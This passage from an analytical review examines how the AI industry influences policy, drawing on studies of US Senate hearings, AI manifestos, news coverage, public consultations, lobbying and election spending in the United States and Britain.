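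### From capability to policy

The most accurate forecasts were about AI's performance on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. Forecasts that AI would soon match people at everything were the least accurate, and most of the large economic predictions are not due yet. Critics who called all these forecasts baseless were therefore wrong about mathematics and programming. They have a better case against executives who took success in those fields as a sign that AI would replace office workers within a year or two.

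Economic effects lag behind capability because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, organisations take time to adopt new tools. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms. Of those with at least 20 employees, 67 per cent used generative AI in early 2026, mostly in a limited or experimental way. Only 31 per cent of the users had seen productivity rise, or about one firm in five overall. Firms that wanted to go further most often named a lack of uses as the main obstacle. But they expected larger gains within three years, so low figures now are weak evidence that the gains will never come.

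Even a confirmed forecast is consistent with conflicting policies. METR's doubling time strengthens the case for preparing early, but ministers who accept it can still disagree about whether audits work, who should pay for them and how much a country loses by coming second.

Officials also have to make decisions before the results are in. When Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, neither the Riemann proof that supports her forecast nor the failed Epoch AI experiment that counts against it was available as evidence. A treasury that had spent money based on her forecast would have needed good reasons in 2025, because a theorem proved eighteen months later could not have informed its decision.

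## What studies of hearings, official documents and news coverage found

Lawmakers who must act before anyone can check a forecast depend on what witnesses, advisers and journalists tell them. Researchers have looked for the industry's influence in hearings, official documents and news coverage, using two main methods. Content analysis sorts text into categories and counts how often each appears, for example by noting the employer of every person a newspaper quotes. In thematic analysis, which relies more on interpretation, a researcher reads a transcript closely, labels passages that express similar ideas and groups the labels into a few themes. This can pick up an assumption that speakers share but never state, although two readers may disagree about whether it is there.

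Researchers can use either method to establish who spoke and which claims recurred, but not why a legislature acted as it did, a limit that Entman noted for frames. Both methods also miss advice that a senator takes in private.

### Who testified in the Senate

Leach studied the six hearings of "Oversight of AI", a series that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held while Democrats controlled the Senate. The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony on subjects including journalism, election deepfakes and general rules for AI. Leach first classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, then labelled passages of up to six lines and wrote notes on recurring ideas about AI.

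The search drew on Lukes's account of power that shapes what people want and Langdon Winner's account of beliefs about technology that keep objections from getting a fair hearing. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It suited large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued over the use of public money, many people regarded the harvester's opponents as enemies of progress.

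Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of the sixteen as industry representatives. But the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, and its categories give a different breakdown.

| Category in the appendix | Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery, Dario Amodei, William Dally, Brad Smith, Zohaib Ahmed, Ben Colman, Rijul Gupta | 8 |
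| Industry combined with academia or research | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell | 3 |
| Formerly in industry | Helen Toner, William Saunders | 2 |
| Academia, media or government | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis, David Evan Harris, Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch, David Scanlan | 8 |

Industry supplied 38 per cent of the witnesses on the narrowest count. The share rises to 52 per cent if the three people with mixed careers are included, and to 62 per cent if the two former insiders are included as well. The wider counts include some of the industry's best-known critics. Marcus told the senators that AGI was not close, and Toner had sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023.

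The critics get more support from who was missing from the witness list. No witness spoke for a trade union, or for people denied a job or a loan by software. Anyone can send written comments to an agency, but a committee invites its witnesses, so these absences partly reflect the senators' choices.

### Three ideas that senators shared with the companies

The first idea Leach identifies is that AI will bring vast benefits. At the opening hearing Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without repeating Altman's qualification.

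Leach's other examples are less clear. Senator Dick Durbin called AI's potential enormous, but said only that drug companies "could" use it to find possible treatments. Senator Cory Booker said that technology and innovation made this the best time to be alive, a general faith in progress that need not come from AI companies. The boldest figure came from an academic, the Berkeley computer scientist Russell, who estimated AGI's value at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach calculates that this is about 222 times the value of the American stock market. Russell did not explain the estimate at the hearing.

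The second idea is that nobody can stop AI. Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Booker used the same image. Altman described a choice between releasing AI gradually, so that society could adjust, and building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Both options assume that somebody builds it. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away" but said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

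Blumenthal's remark is the best evidence of narrowing in the study. Bengio and Russell, who testified at the same hearing, had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause therefore had supporters in the room, as Bachrach and Baratz's standard requires, and the chair dismissed it with a prediction instead of arguing that it would do harm. However, Blumenthal's reason was that companies were in a gold rush, which doesn't depend on expecting superhuman AI soon.

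Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that serves the country's interests and values. Montgomery, of IBM, asked for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself and would protect innovation. Gupta, who ran a company called DeepMedia, mentioned a state-driven Chinese approach to regulation, a rights-based European one and a market-based American one, then warned Congress against the Chinese approach. In the passage that Leach quotes, no one mentions the European approach again or argues against it.

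Leach finds it contradictory that witnesses called AI unstoppable and also feared regulation would stall it. The two beliefs are compatible if a witness thinks somebody will build AI whatever Congress does, and American law affects only whether Americans build it first. The case against regulation then depends on a claim about China, which the senators could have examined separately.

### Whether the senators were repeating the industry

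Leach writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry representatives had set it out, but the order of the hearings does not fit the main examples. Senator Chris Coons warned at the first hearing that China wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, but Dally did not testify until the third hearing and Gupta until the fifth. (Leach attributes one of Dally's remarks to the first hearing, but Dally did not appear there.) Booker also mentioned the genie two hearings before Dally did. The senators may have heard such things from companies in private, or both groups may have been repeating a cliché. The paper's clearest case of a senator following a company is its pair of quotations about cancer and climate change.

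Leach also selected and labelled the passages alone, and reports no check of whether a second person would label them the same way. Nor does Leach count how many passages expressed or disputed each idea, so a reader cannot tell how typical the quotations are.

Leach looked for ideas that drew on familiar visions of progress or on the industry's account of the public interest, so a senator's plan to restrain the companies would not have counted as a theme. In June 2023, for example, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post. That September they published an outline for a law that would have an independent body license developers of the most advanced models and let people sue over harms.

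Leach is therefore wrong to conclude that Blumenthal would not consider regulation to limit the companies' power. The industry may still have influenced the senators' plans, since Altman had proposed a licensing agency at the first hearing and licences can protect established firms. A more accurate reading is that these senators had given up on stopping AI but still wanted to decide who could build it.

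The hearings reveal little about whether speakers expected AGI soon, because people can believe that AI will bring huge benefits, that nobody can stop it and that America must lead, while expecting AGI to take generations. Blumenthal's "couple of years" is the only senator's remark in the paper that resembles a short timeline.

### Three manifestos and four questions

People far from the industry can also treat one future as settled. Oldenburg and Papyshev used four sets of questions to compare one text from each of their three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, represents the advocates of existential risk. The investor Marc Andreessen represents the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with communities that technology has harmed, represents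 the critical scholars.

| Question | MIRI, *The Problem* | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What future does the text describe? | Catastrophe, unless governments halt or strictly limit development | Growth and abundance, perhaps among the stars | Technology that serves marginalised communities, which may also refuse it |
| Who gains or loses, and which values matter? | All of humanity may lose; safety and survival | Entrepreneurs lead and markets benefit everyone; ambition and efficiency | Elites gain at present; solidarity and justice |
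| How does AI fit into the history of science? | Machines take over research from people | It multiplies human intelligence and speeds up progress | Its effects depend on who uses it and how |
| Can people change the outcome? | Only through urgent international action | Only by leaving markets free | Only through community resistance and reform |

In their reading, each group describes the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt that group's remedy. Those who warn of existential risk push for central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars regard reform as futile. This supports the claim that confident stories about AI narrow debate, but weakens the claim that the narrowing favours industry. Of the three remedies, only the accelerationist one, Andreessen's, plainly suits the companies. MIRI, which warns of existential risk, wants a global "off switch" for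 the development of superintelligence, which would end the leading laboratories' main project.

Three texts are too few to represent three movements, and the charge of fatalism against the critical scholars is particularly weak. DAIR's document recommends paying community members for their part in research and involving them from the first idea to publication. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that the critical scholars favour regulation and influenced the EU's AI Act.

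Oldenburg and Papyshev also look for deterministic thinking in official policy, with mixed results. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI says that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership", which fits the accelerationists' picture of a race. They praise Britain's AI Security Institute for studying bias and misuse as well as catastrophic risks. They count the AI Act as deterministic because it sorts systems into categories of risk in advance. Fire codes do the same, so the label does little to distinguish policies shaped by hype from ordinary precaution. They also say that they cannot tell how any of these ideas reached policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

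A 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach read official documents more systematically, comparing AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they planned to develop it in different ways, so talk of inevitability still left room for different policies. Such talk predates ChatGPT, and it appeared even in China, where American companies had little chance of influencing official language.

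### Vague promises and confident deadlines

Two other studies explain the influence of AI talk in nearly opposite ways. Belsunces Gonçalves argues in an account of "deep hype" that promises of AGI last because they are so uncertain. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) object in *Creating certainty where there is none* that commentators sound far too sure. Both can be right about the same speech, since an executive can be vague about what AGI is but confident that it will arrive.

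In a theoretical paper, Belsunces Gonçalves draws on statements and documents by AGI's leading promoters, without explaining how many there were or how they were chosen. The paper sorts the promoters' uncertainties about AGI into nine kinds. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what it would be for, when it would arrive and how it would make money. Five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Each lets promoters adjust a promise that is going badly. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that deep hype narrows political debate by making resistance look futile.

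The examples do not always support this. Belsunces Gonçalves describes an ever-receding horizon, but the paper reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, forecast in 2011 a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. The predicted date had moved by only two years in fourteen. The paper also places the open letter calling for a pause six days after Altman's Senate testimony, when the letter came out almost eight weeks before it. The order matters in an argument about who set off the debate.

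A bigger problem is that the paper treats calls for a pause, proposals for safety rules and attacks on all regulation as ways for the same technology elite to keep its power. These people may share an exaggerated view of AI, but if every position they take counts as influence over regulation, nothing they say could be evidence against the theory.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues describe their material more explicitly. They selected 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release: 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by "catastrophists", 5 by critics and 3 that mixed several views. They chose texts that the press and other commentators had discussed widely. They compared the technical claims with AI research and asked what kind of politics the language encouraged. They acknowledge that the sample covers a small, highly visible part of the debate,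 and that short pieces for a general audience leave out nuance.

They discuss four themes:

- **Humanity.** Commentators compare machines with human minds and say that AI affects "humanity" as a whole. This makes it harder for the groups that AI harms most, such as badly paid data workers, to organise around their own interests.
- **Agency.** Commentators describe AI as something that escapes control, which draws attention away from the people who build it and decide where to use it.
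- **Economics.** Enthusiasts treat free competition as the natural route to progress, while catastrophists want regulation but concentrate on threats to human existence.
- **Time.** Commentators say that change is accelerating and that society must act at once.

The last theme, urgency, is the most relevant to policy because democratic decisions take time, and an emergency gives an advantage to people who already have the expertise, often those at the company that issued the warning. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues notice the same urgency among the critics, who wrote in reply to the pause letter that "it is indeed time to act" against exploitative companies.

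The study's argument is plausible, but it overlooks proposals in some of the urgent texts, such as a six-month pause, that would have given legislatures more time to deliberate. The study also examines no decision that officials rushed, so it shows how an emergency could shrink democratic choice but not that one did. Some of its technical objections are also out of date. It cites GPT-4's failures at arithmetic as a reason to doubt rapid progress, but later models are much better at arithmetic. The political argument doesn't depend on these objections, because even a well-founded deadline can crowd out deliberation.

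Several of these scholars reached similar conclusions partly by reading the same two texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Altman's testimony of May 2023 appears in Leach's paper, Belsunces Gonçalves's paper and the Cardiff study. Andreessen's manifesto appears in Belsunces Gonçalves's paper, the Cardiff study, and Oldenburg and Papyshev's paper.

### From product news to political drama

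News coverage reaches far more people, and researchers have studied much more of it. In 2018 British journalists covered AI largely as business news. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of reporting by six mainstream outlets and found that it often amplified companies' claims about the value of their own products. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles analysed concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33 per cent of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

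Even then, news outlets covered present harms. Brennen and Nielsen found that left-leaning outlets emphasised ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning ones focused on economics and geopolitics.

Later researchers used different categories, so the change in subject and tone is easier to see than any change in the percentages. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a newer study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, who examined *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less promotion than critics of the press had assumed. The newspapers were fascinated by ChatGPT, but they also described a struggle over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens. All three compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

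Other counts suggest that coverage has become more negative. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13 per cent concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. Be Broadcast, a commercial firm, examined more than 80,000 segments of British radio and television over eight months and judged the coverage of AI overwhelmingly negative, according to Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative*. Negative coverage can still be hype, since a story claiming that machines will soon destroy every job exaggerates what they can do, but it is no longer free advertising of the kind that Brennen and Nielsen found.

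Technology companies have remained prominent sources, at least in *The New York Times*. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) studied a sample of the newspaper's articles from January to March 2024. People who worked in commercial technology made up 67 per cent of the people quoted, while people from civil society organisations made up only 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned. The newspaper tended to call company employees "experts" without qualification, but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Comparing the 67 per cent with the British 33 per cent would exaggerate any increase, because Barakat looked at one American newspaper and counted differently.

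One explanation is that the label "AI" changes whom reporters call. *AI hype in journalism* reports that journalists relied on government officials and administrators when they wrote about "automation", but turned to technology executives once the subject became "AI". Reporters can ask a hospital manager how a scheduling program works on a ward, but for a story about the future of AI they seem to need someone who is building it.

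The largest of these studies is JRC (2025), a report by the European Commission's research centre. It compares 293,729 mainstream media articles published between January 2022 and July 2025 with 4,813 articles from sites that fact-checkers regard as frequent sources of false information. Mainstream articles made up more than 98 per cent of the total, so mainstream media is the first place to look for exaggeration. JRC (2025) also says that coverage influences policy, but a count of articles cannot establish that.

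Magalhães and Smit found that the newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable, which does resemble the critics' claim. Magalhães argues that journalists thereby "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" when they could have given more space to people who reject the technology. Yet the same articles presented AI's course as undecided and showed governments and citizens fighting over it. A reader could easily finish them wanting strict regulation, but probably without having considered that companies might not build the technology at all.

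## What consultation records, lobbying and interviews show

Companies also make their case to governments directly, through written submissions, private meetings and election spending. Submissions are the easiest to study because American agencies publish most of them and later publish their decisions, so anyone can compare what a company asked for with what it got. A match does not prove that the request caused the decision, but the critics' argument would be much weaker if governments mostly refused.

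### Evidence in 2,664 public comments

One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies have the staff to master. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in the comments that American agencies receive when they propose a rule or ask for advice.

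Tran and colleagues found 40 requests for comment, from ten agencies, that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The requests had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed very short comments, most of them from individuals, along with copies from mass campaigns and files they could not read as text, which left 2,664.

A language model then picked out the sources that each comment cited. The researchers tested it on 101 documents they had marked by hand. It found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations, depending on their form, and about four in five of the items it picked out were correct. Longer comments tend to cite more sources, so the researchers compared different kinds of commenter at equal comment length.

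| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how much they cited their own work, although they had also expected businesses to do this more than others, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Of the 779 commenters, 38 supplied 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

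These results count against the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with research in public comments. They are weaker evidence against information capture in general, because Wagner's theory concerns the total volume of material, and comparing comments at equal length ignores volume. Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group. A company can also send twenty pages about its own systems without citing anything. Firms may also leave the documentation to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the firms' rate.

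Tran and colleagues go further and describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", whose varied evidence keeps many policy options open, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow the choice. Their data cannot support this, because they recorded the sources each comment cited but not the policies it favoured, and a campaign group can cite many different papers in support of a single ban.

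Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the comments changed anything. They mention a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If comments matter so little, a company with better ways to reach officials has little reason to write careful ones. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, testimony and the media, none of which they tested.

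### Requests and results in the AI Action Plan

The consultation on America's AI Action Plan allows a closer comparison. In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write the plan. The White House asked for comments in February and published the plan in July. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists its three parts as innovation, infrastructure and global influence.

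Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, examined the 10,068 comments before the plan came out. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to sort the rest. After discarding 485 as off-topic or too vague, they counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last label is misleading because it covers private individuals, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. According to IAPP's *AI in every home*, only about 755 of the comments came from organisations and academics.

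The close reading is more useful than the totals. Most technology companies wanted light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws, but they disagreed about much else. Anthropic asked for compulsory tests of models that might threaten national security, while IBM preferred voluntary assessments. Meta opposed export controls on models that anyone can download, and Anthropic wanted strict controls. Carvão and colleagues also describe 463 comments. Many of the commenters called AI a form of theft from artists, and some of them asked the government, on the public record, to halt AI development.

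OpenAI's submission (2025) is the clearest case of a company linking its requests to the premise. OpenAI first tells the White House that the American industry is approaching AGI and that China's Communist Party is determined to overtake it by 2030. It then argues that people need protection from "layers of laws and bureaucracy" that would keep AGI's benefits from them, and makes its requests on that basis. The table compares these requests with those of other companies and groups, and with what the government had done by the end of July 2025.

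| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and power supply, with exemptions from environmental review | OpenAI | Granted, partly through a binding order |
| Loans, tax incentives and guaranteed government purchases for AI infrastructure | OpenAI | Granted in principle: an order told the Commerce Department to offer such support |
| Encouragement of openly released models | Meta, IBM | Granted |
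| One "front door" to the federal government for AI companies | OpenAI | Granted: the Commerce Department gave this role to its renamed AI Safety Institute |
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, investors | Partly granted: the plan proposed steering federal money away from states with "burdensome" rules |
| Tests of powerful models for national security risks | Anthropic | Partly granted: the government would run tests, but companies could decline |
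| A three-tier system for exporting chips, with more countries in the top tier | OpenAI | Refused: the administration had announced in May that it would scrap the system |
| Legally enforceable audits for bias | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Refused: the plan told the standards agency to delete diversity from its guidance on AI risk |
| Protection for training on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Ignored in the plan, though Trump supported it in the speech that launched it |
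| A duty on AI companies to give public universities computing power | OpenAI | Ignored: the plan relied on voluntary partnerships |
| Public comment before agencies buy AI systems | The Electronic Frontier Foundation | Ignored |

Companies did far better than the civil rights groups. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as the industry's dream. In a second submission that October, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased with how the plan treated AI. ITPro's *Does the US AI Action Plan add up* counts the administration's support for training on copyrighted material as another gain for developers, but the courts will decide whether such training is legal unless Congress does. The administration also took steps the industry disliked. One order issued with the plan told agencies not to buy "woke" AI, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association,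 complained that the order's language was ambiguous.

It is harder to show that the submissions caused the results. Trump's January 2025 order had already set the goal of American dominance in AI. OpenAI quoted that order at the top of its submission, and on financing it said it supported "the solutions already proposed by this Administration". A company that asks for what a president already wants will get much of it, whether or not its submission influenced him. The aim of leading in AI without stifling innovation was also common outside the companies. Just Security found it in submissions from a range of respondents, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and national security research centres.

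Companies may have had more influence in conversations with officials. Chris Lehane, who signed OpenAI's submission, called the administration "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Nobody has published a record of those talks.

The premise explains even less of the outcome. The plan compares AI to an industrial revolution but gives no date for AGI, and an administration that expected AI to become only a large and profitable industry would have had the same reasons to speed up permits for power stations. Enforceable bias audits had real supporters but were not adopted. They would probably have failed whatever officials believed about AGI, because the administration was removing diversity policies throughout the government at the time, even though their failure looks like the narrowing that critics describe.

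A company can also get what it asked for and have it turn out badly. OpenAI had wanted its "front door" to be a voluntary partnership that rewarded companies with protection from state laws. By the spring of 2026, the administration was alarmed by what new models could do to computer security. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the administration assigned the same office to review models. A few months later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

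### Britain's copyright consultation

The British government's initial proposal would have helped AI developers, and it met overwhelming opposition. British law generally requires permission to copy copyrighted work for commercial purposes. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception that would let developers train models on any work they could lawfully access, unless the owner had opted out. The consultation also offered three alternatives: leaving the law unchanged, requiring a licence in every case, or creating a broad exception that owners could not opt out of.

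Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) report in *Dream Machine* that the government received 11,514 responses, 10,112 of them through its online form. Of the online responses, 88 per cent wanted licences in every case and 3 per cent chose the government's preferred option.

People choose whether to answer a consultation, and creative workers had campaigned hard, so the figures show how strongly those affected felt but are weak evidence of what the wider public thought. The government had meant its option as a compromise, but it had little support among developers either. OpenAI complained in its submission to the White House that letting owners reserve their rights would create the same barriers in Britain as in the EU.

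Ministers then retreated in stages. In spring 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose which works they had used, and the government used its Commons majority to remove the amendments. Its data bill passed in June, after it promised a report and an economic assessment within nine months. In that report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence before changing the law.

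Developers therefore did not get their exception, which counts against the idea that the industry simply gets what it asks for. Creators did not get a licensing or disclosure duty either. The old law still formally protects them, but owners will struggle to enforce it if they cannot see a model's training data or if a company copied their work abroad. In 2025 Getty Images dropped the part of its British case against Stability AI that concerned training, because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The delay left AI companies worse off than the exception would have, but better off than compulsory licences would have.

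The dispute also does not fit the pattern that critics of AI hype predict. Ministers defended the exception mainly as a way to attract investment, and creators' preferred option stayed in the debate throughout. However, opponents of the proposal included record labels, publishers and famous musicians, who know how to get ministers' attention, while people rejected by recruitment software have no comparable organisation.

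### What policy experts said in private

Much of the industry's influence leaves no public record, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who had observed it. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, with a few in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI.

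Agenda-setting came up as an important route of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other. One interviewee said that "the battle is being fought on the front of agenda-setting". Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

The interviewees' examples are more informative than the counts. Interviewees said that companies warned of losing a race with China, presented safety and innovation as opposites, and offered their own voluntary policies as the starting point for law. Companies also tended to move disputes into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military will always know better.

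None of these tactics requires lawmakers to believe that AGI is near. A lawmaker who expected AI to improve slowly could still fear China or get lost in the technical details. One researcher complained that attention to generated text and images had let policing, surveillance and military uses go ignored. This is the displacement that critics describe, but here it was caused by popular products rather than predictions of superintelligence. The interviews therefore give much stronger support to the view that industry shapes the agenda than to the view that it does so by promoting the belief that AGI is near.

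The interviews also help to choose between the critics' arguments. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One, an economist, thought it made no sense to speak of legal barriers when training a model could cost a billion dollars, which already kept rivals out.

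The figure of 15 out of 17 should be treated with some caution. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms, including agenda-setting, and asked which mattered most. Some may have recognised a mechanism in the table that they would not have raised themselves. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded company employees, who know most about what companies say in private. The interviews also predate the second Trump administration.

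Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. Calling a policy captured means judging it against the public interest, and the experts named 14 goals that AI regulation might serve. People who disagree about whether regulation should mainly prevent harm or help innovation will also disagree about which laws are captured.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are less cautious in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identify 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and argue that the problem is an emergency. The dominant stories were the familiar ones that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. But a company that hires a former official has only gained a means of influence, so counting such cases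 shows how hard the industry tries to influence policy, not how often it succeeds.

Fear of regulatory capture can also be used to argue for leaving companies alone. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology firms are likely to shape any law written to restrain them. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should seldom write special rules for new technology and should rely on courts to apply general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a related charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Dickinson's proposal for avoiding capture comes close to the absence of AI rules that Wei and colleagues' interviewees saw as a likely result of it.

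### Too new for law, but good enough for a promise

Safety research can also help a company argue against regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's observation that firms can use technology to reduce what the law costs them. Its best example is evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities.

Several companies have promised to add protections if a model reaches a certain level in such tests. Anthropic has said its evaluations provide "strong evidence", and OpenAI has called its own "science-backed". Yet in 2023 OpenAI told the American government that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". Writing about a California safety bill in 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which the tests are treated as rigorous enough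 to justify trusting a company's promises but too immature to justify a law. In their account, governments and companies then pay for more research, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific.

The two statements are compatible, because a test can be good enough to make a careful company pause but too unreliable for a court to use in imposing a fine. Anthropic told California's governor in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which is evidence against the view that it aimed to prevent any law. The argument that tests are too immature is weakest against process rules, such as the incident reports and outside assessments that Casper and colleagues recommend.

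Yew and Judge also describe two requests that Google made in 2021, when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Google wanted open-source software left out of the law, and the final Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency duties. Google also argued that techniques for protecting privacy would make it hard to comply with the draft's rules on datasets, but the final Act has no explicit exemption for those techniques. The open-source exemption is uncertain evidence of Google's influence, because non-profit groups such as Creative Commons also campaigned to protect open-source developers.

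In another case, officials repeated a company's description of its own product. Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. The European Parliament's archive unit said in documents that the method "ensures" that the AI follows its rules, a stronger claim than any training method justifies. The unit repeated this safety claim without much scrutiny, but it does not make laws.

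Yew and Judge are concerned that officials who look only at the stated purpose of a safety technique will miss what else it does for the company, though they do not argue that such techniques don't work. They note, for example, that Britain's AI Security Institute often keeps private both its test results and whether companies acted on them. The public then has to trust the institute as well as the company.

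### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying on AI grew quickly once chatbots became popular. Wei and colleagues cite the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the meetings about AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

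The companies that talk most about AGI do not spend the most on lobbying. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the US federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and Meta lobbies on many besides AI, including child safety and privacy. The disclosure forms do not show how much of the money went on AI, or how much went on arguing that AGI was near.

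Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light national rules in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million, mainly on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

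The sums known by early 2026 therefore heavily favoured lighter regulation, which supports the critics' view of the industry's power. They fit the theory about the premise less well. Anthropic has pressed short timelines on governments as hard as any company, and it paid for the campaign in favour of rules. Marc Andreessen, whose firm helped pay for the larger campaign against them, regards fear of AI as a mistake. A critic could reply that Anthropic expects to profit from the rules it supports, but would need to identify which rules would benefit the company.

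Election spending can influence legislators even when it doesn't change who wins. Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress, and other legislators could see that sponsoring such a law might make them targets too. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described an earlier case. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not, and many elected officials took this to mean that the firm would fight any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who drops a bill for fear of such opposition is yielding to power in Bachrach and Baratz's strict sense. The interviewee did not name a bill that anyone had dropped.

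## Two industry claims traced into official policy

Records of meetings and donations show who tried to influence a government, but they seldom show which decisions would have been different without that influence. Political scientists try to find this out through process tracing. A researcher takes one decision, sets out each step between the supposed cause and the outcome, and looks for evidence of each one in drafts, dates, minutes and the memories of people who were there. They also ask, at each step, what else could have caused the same result.

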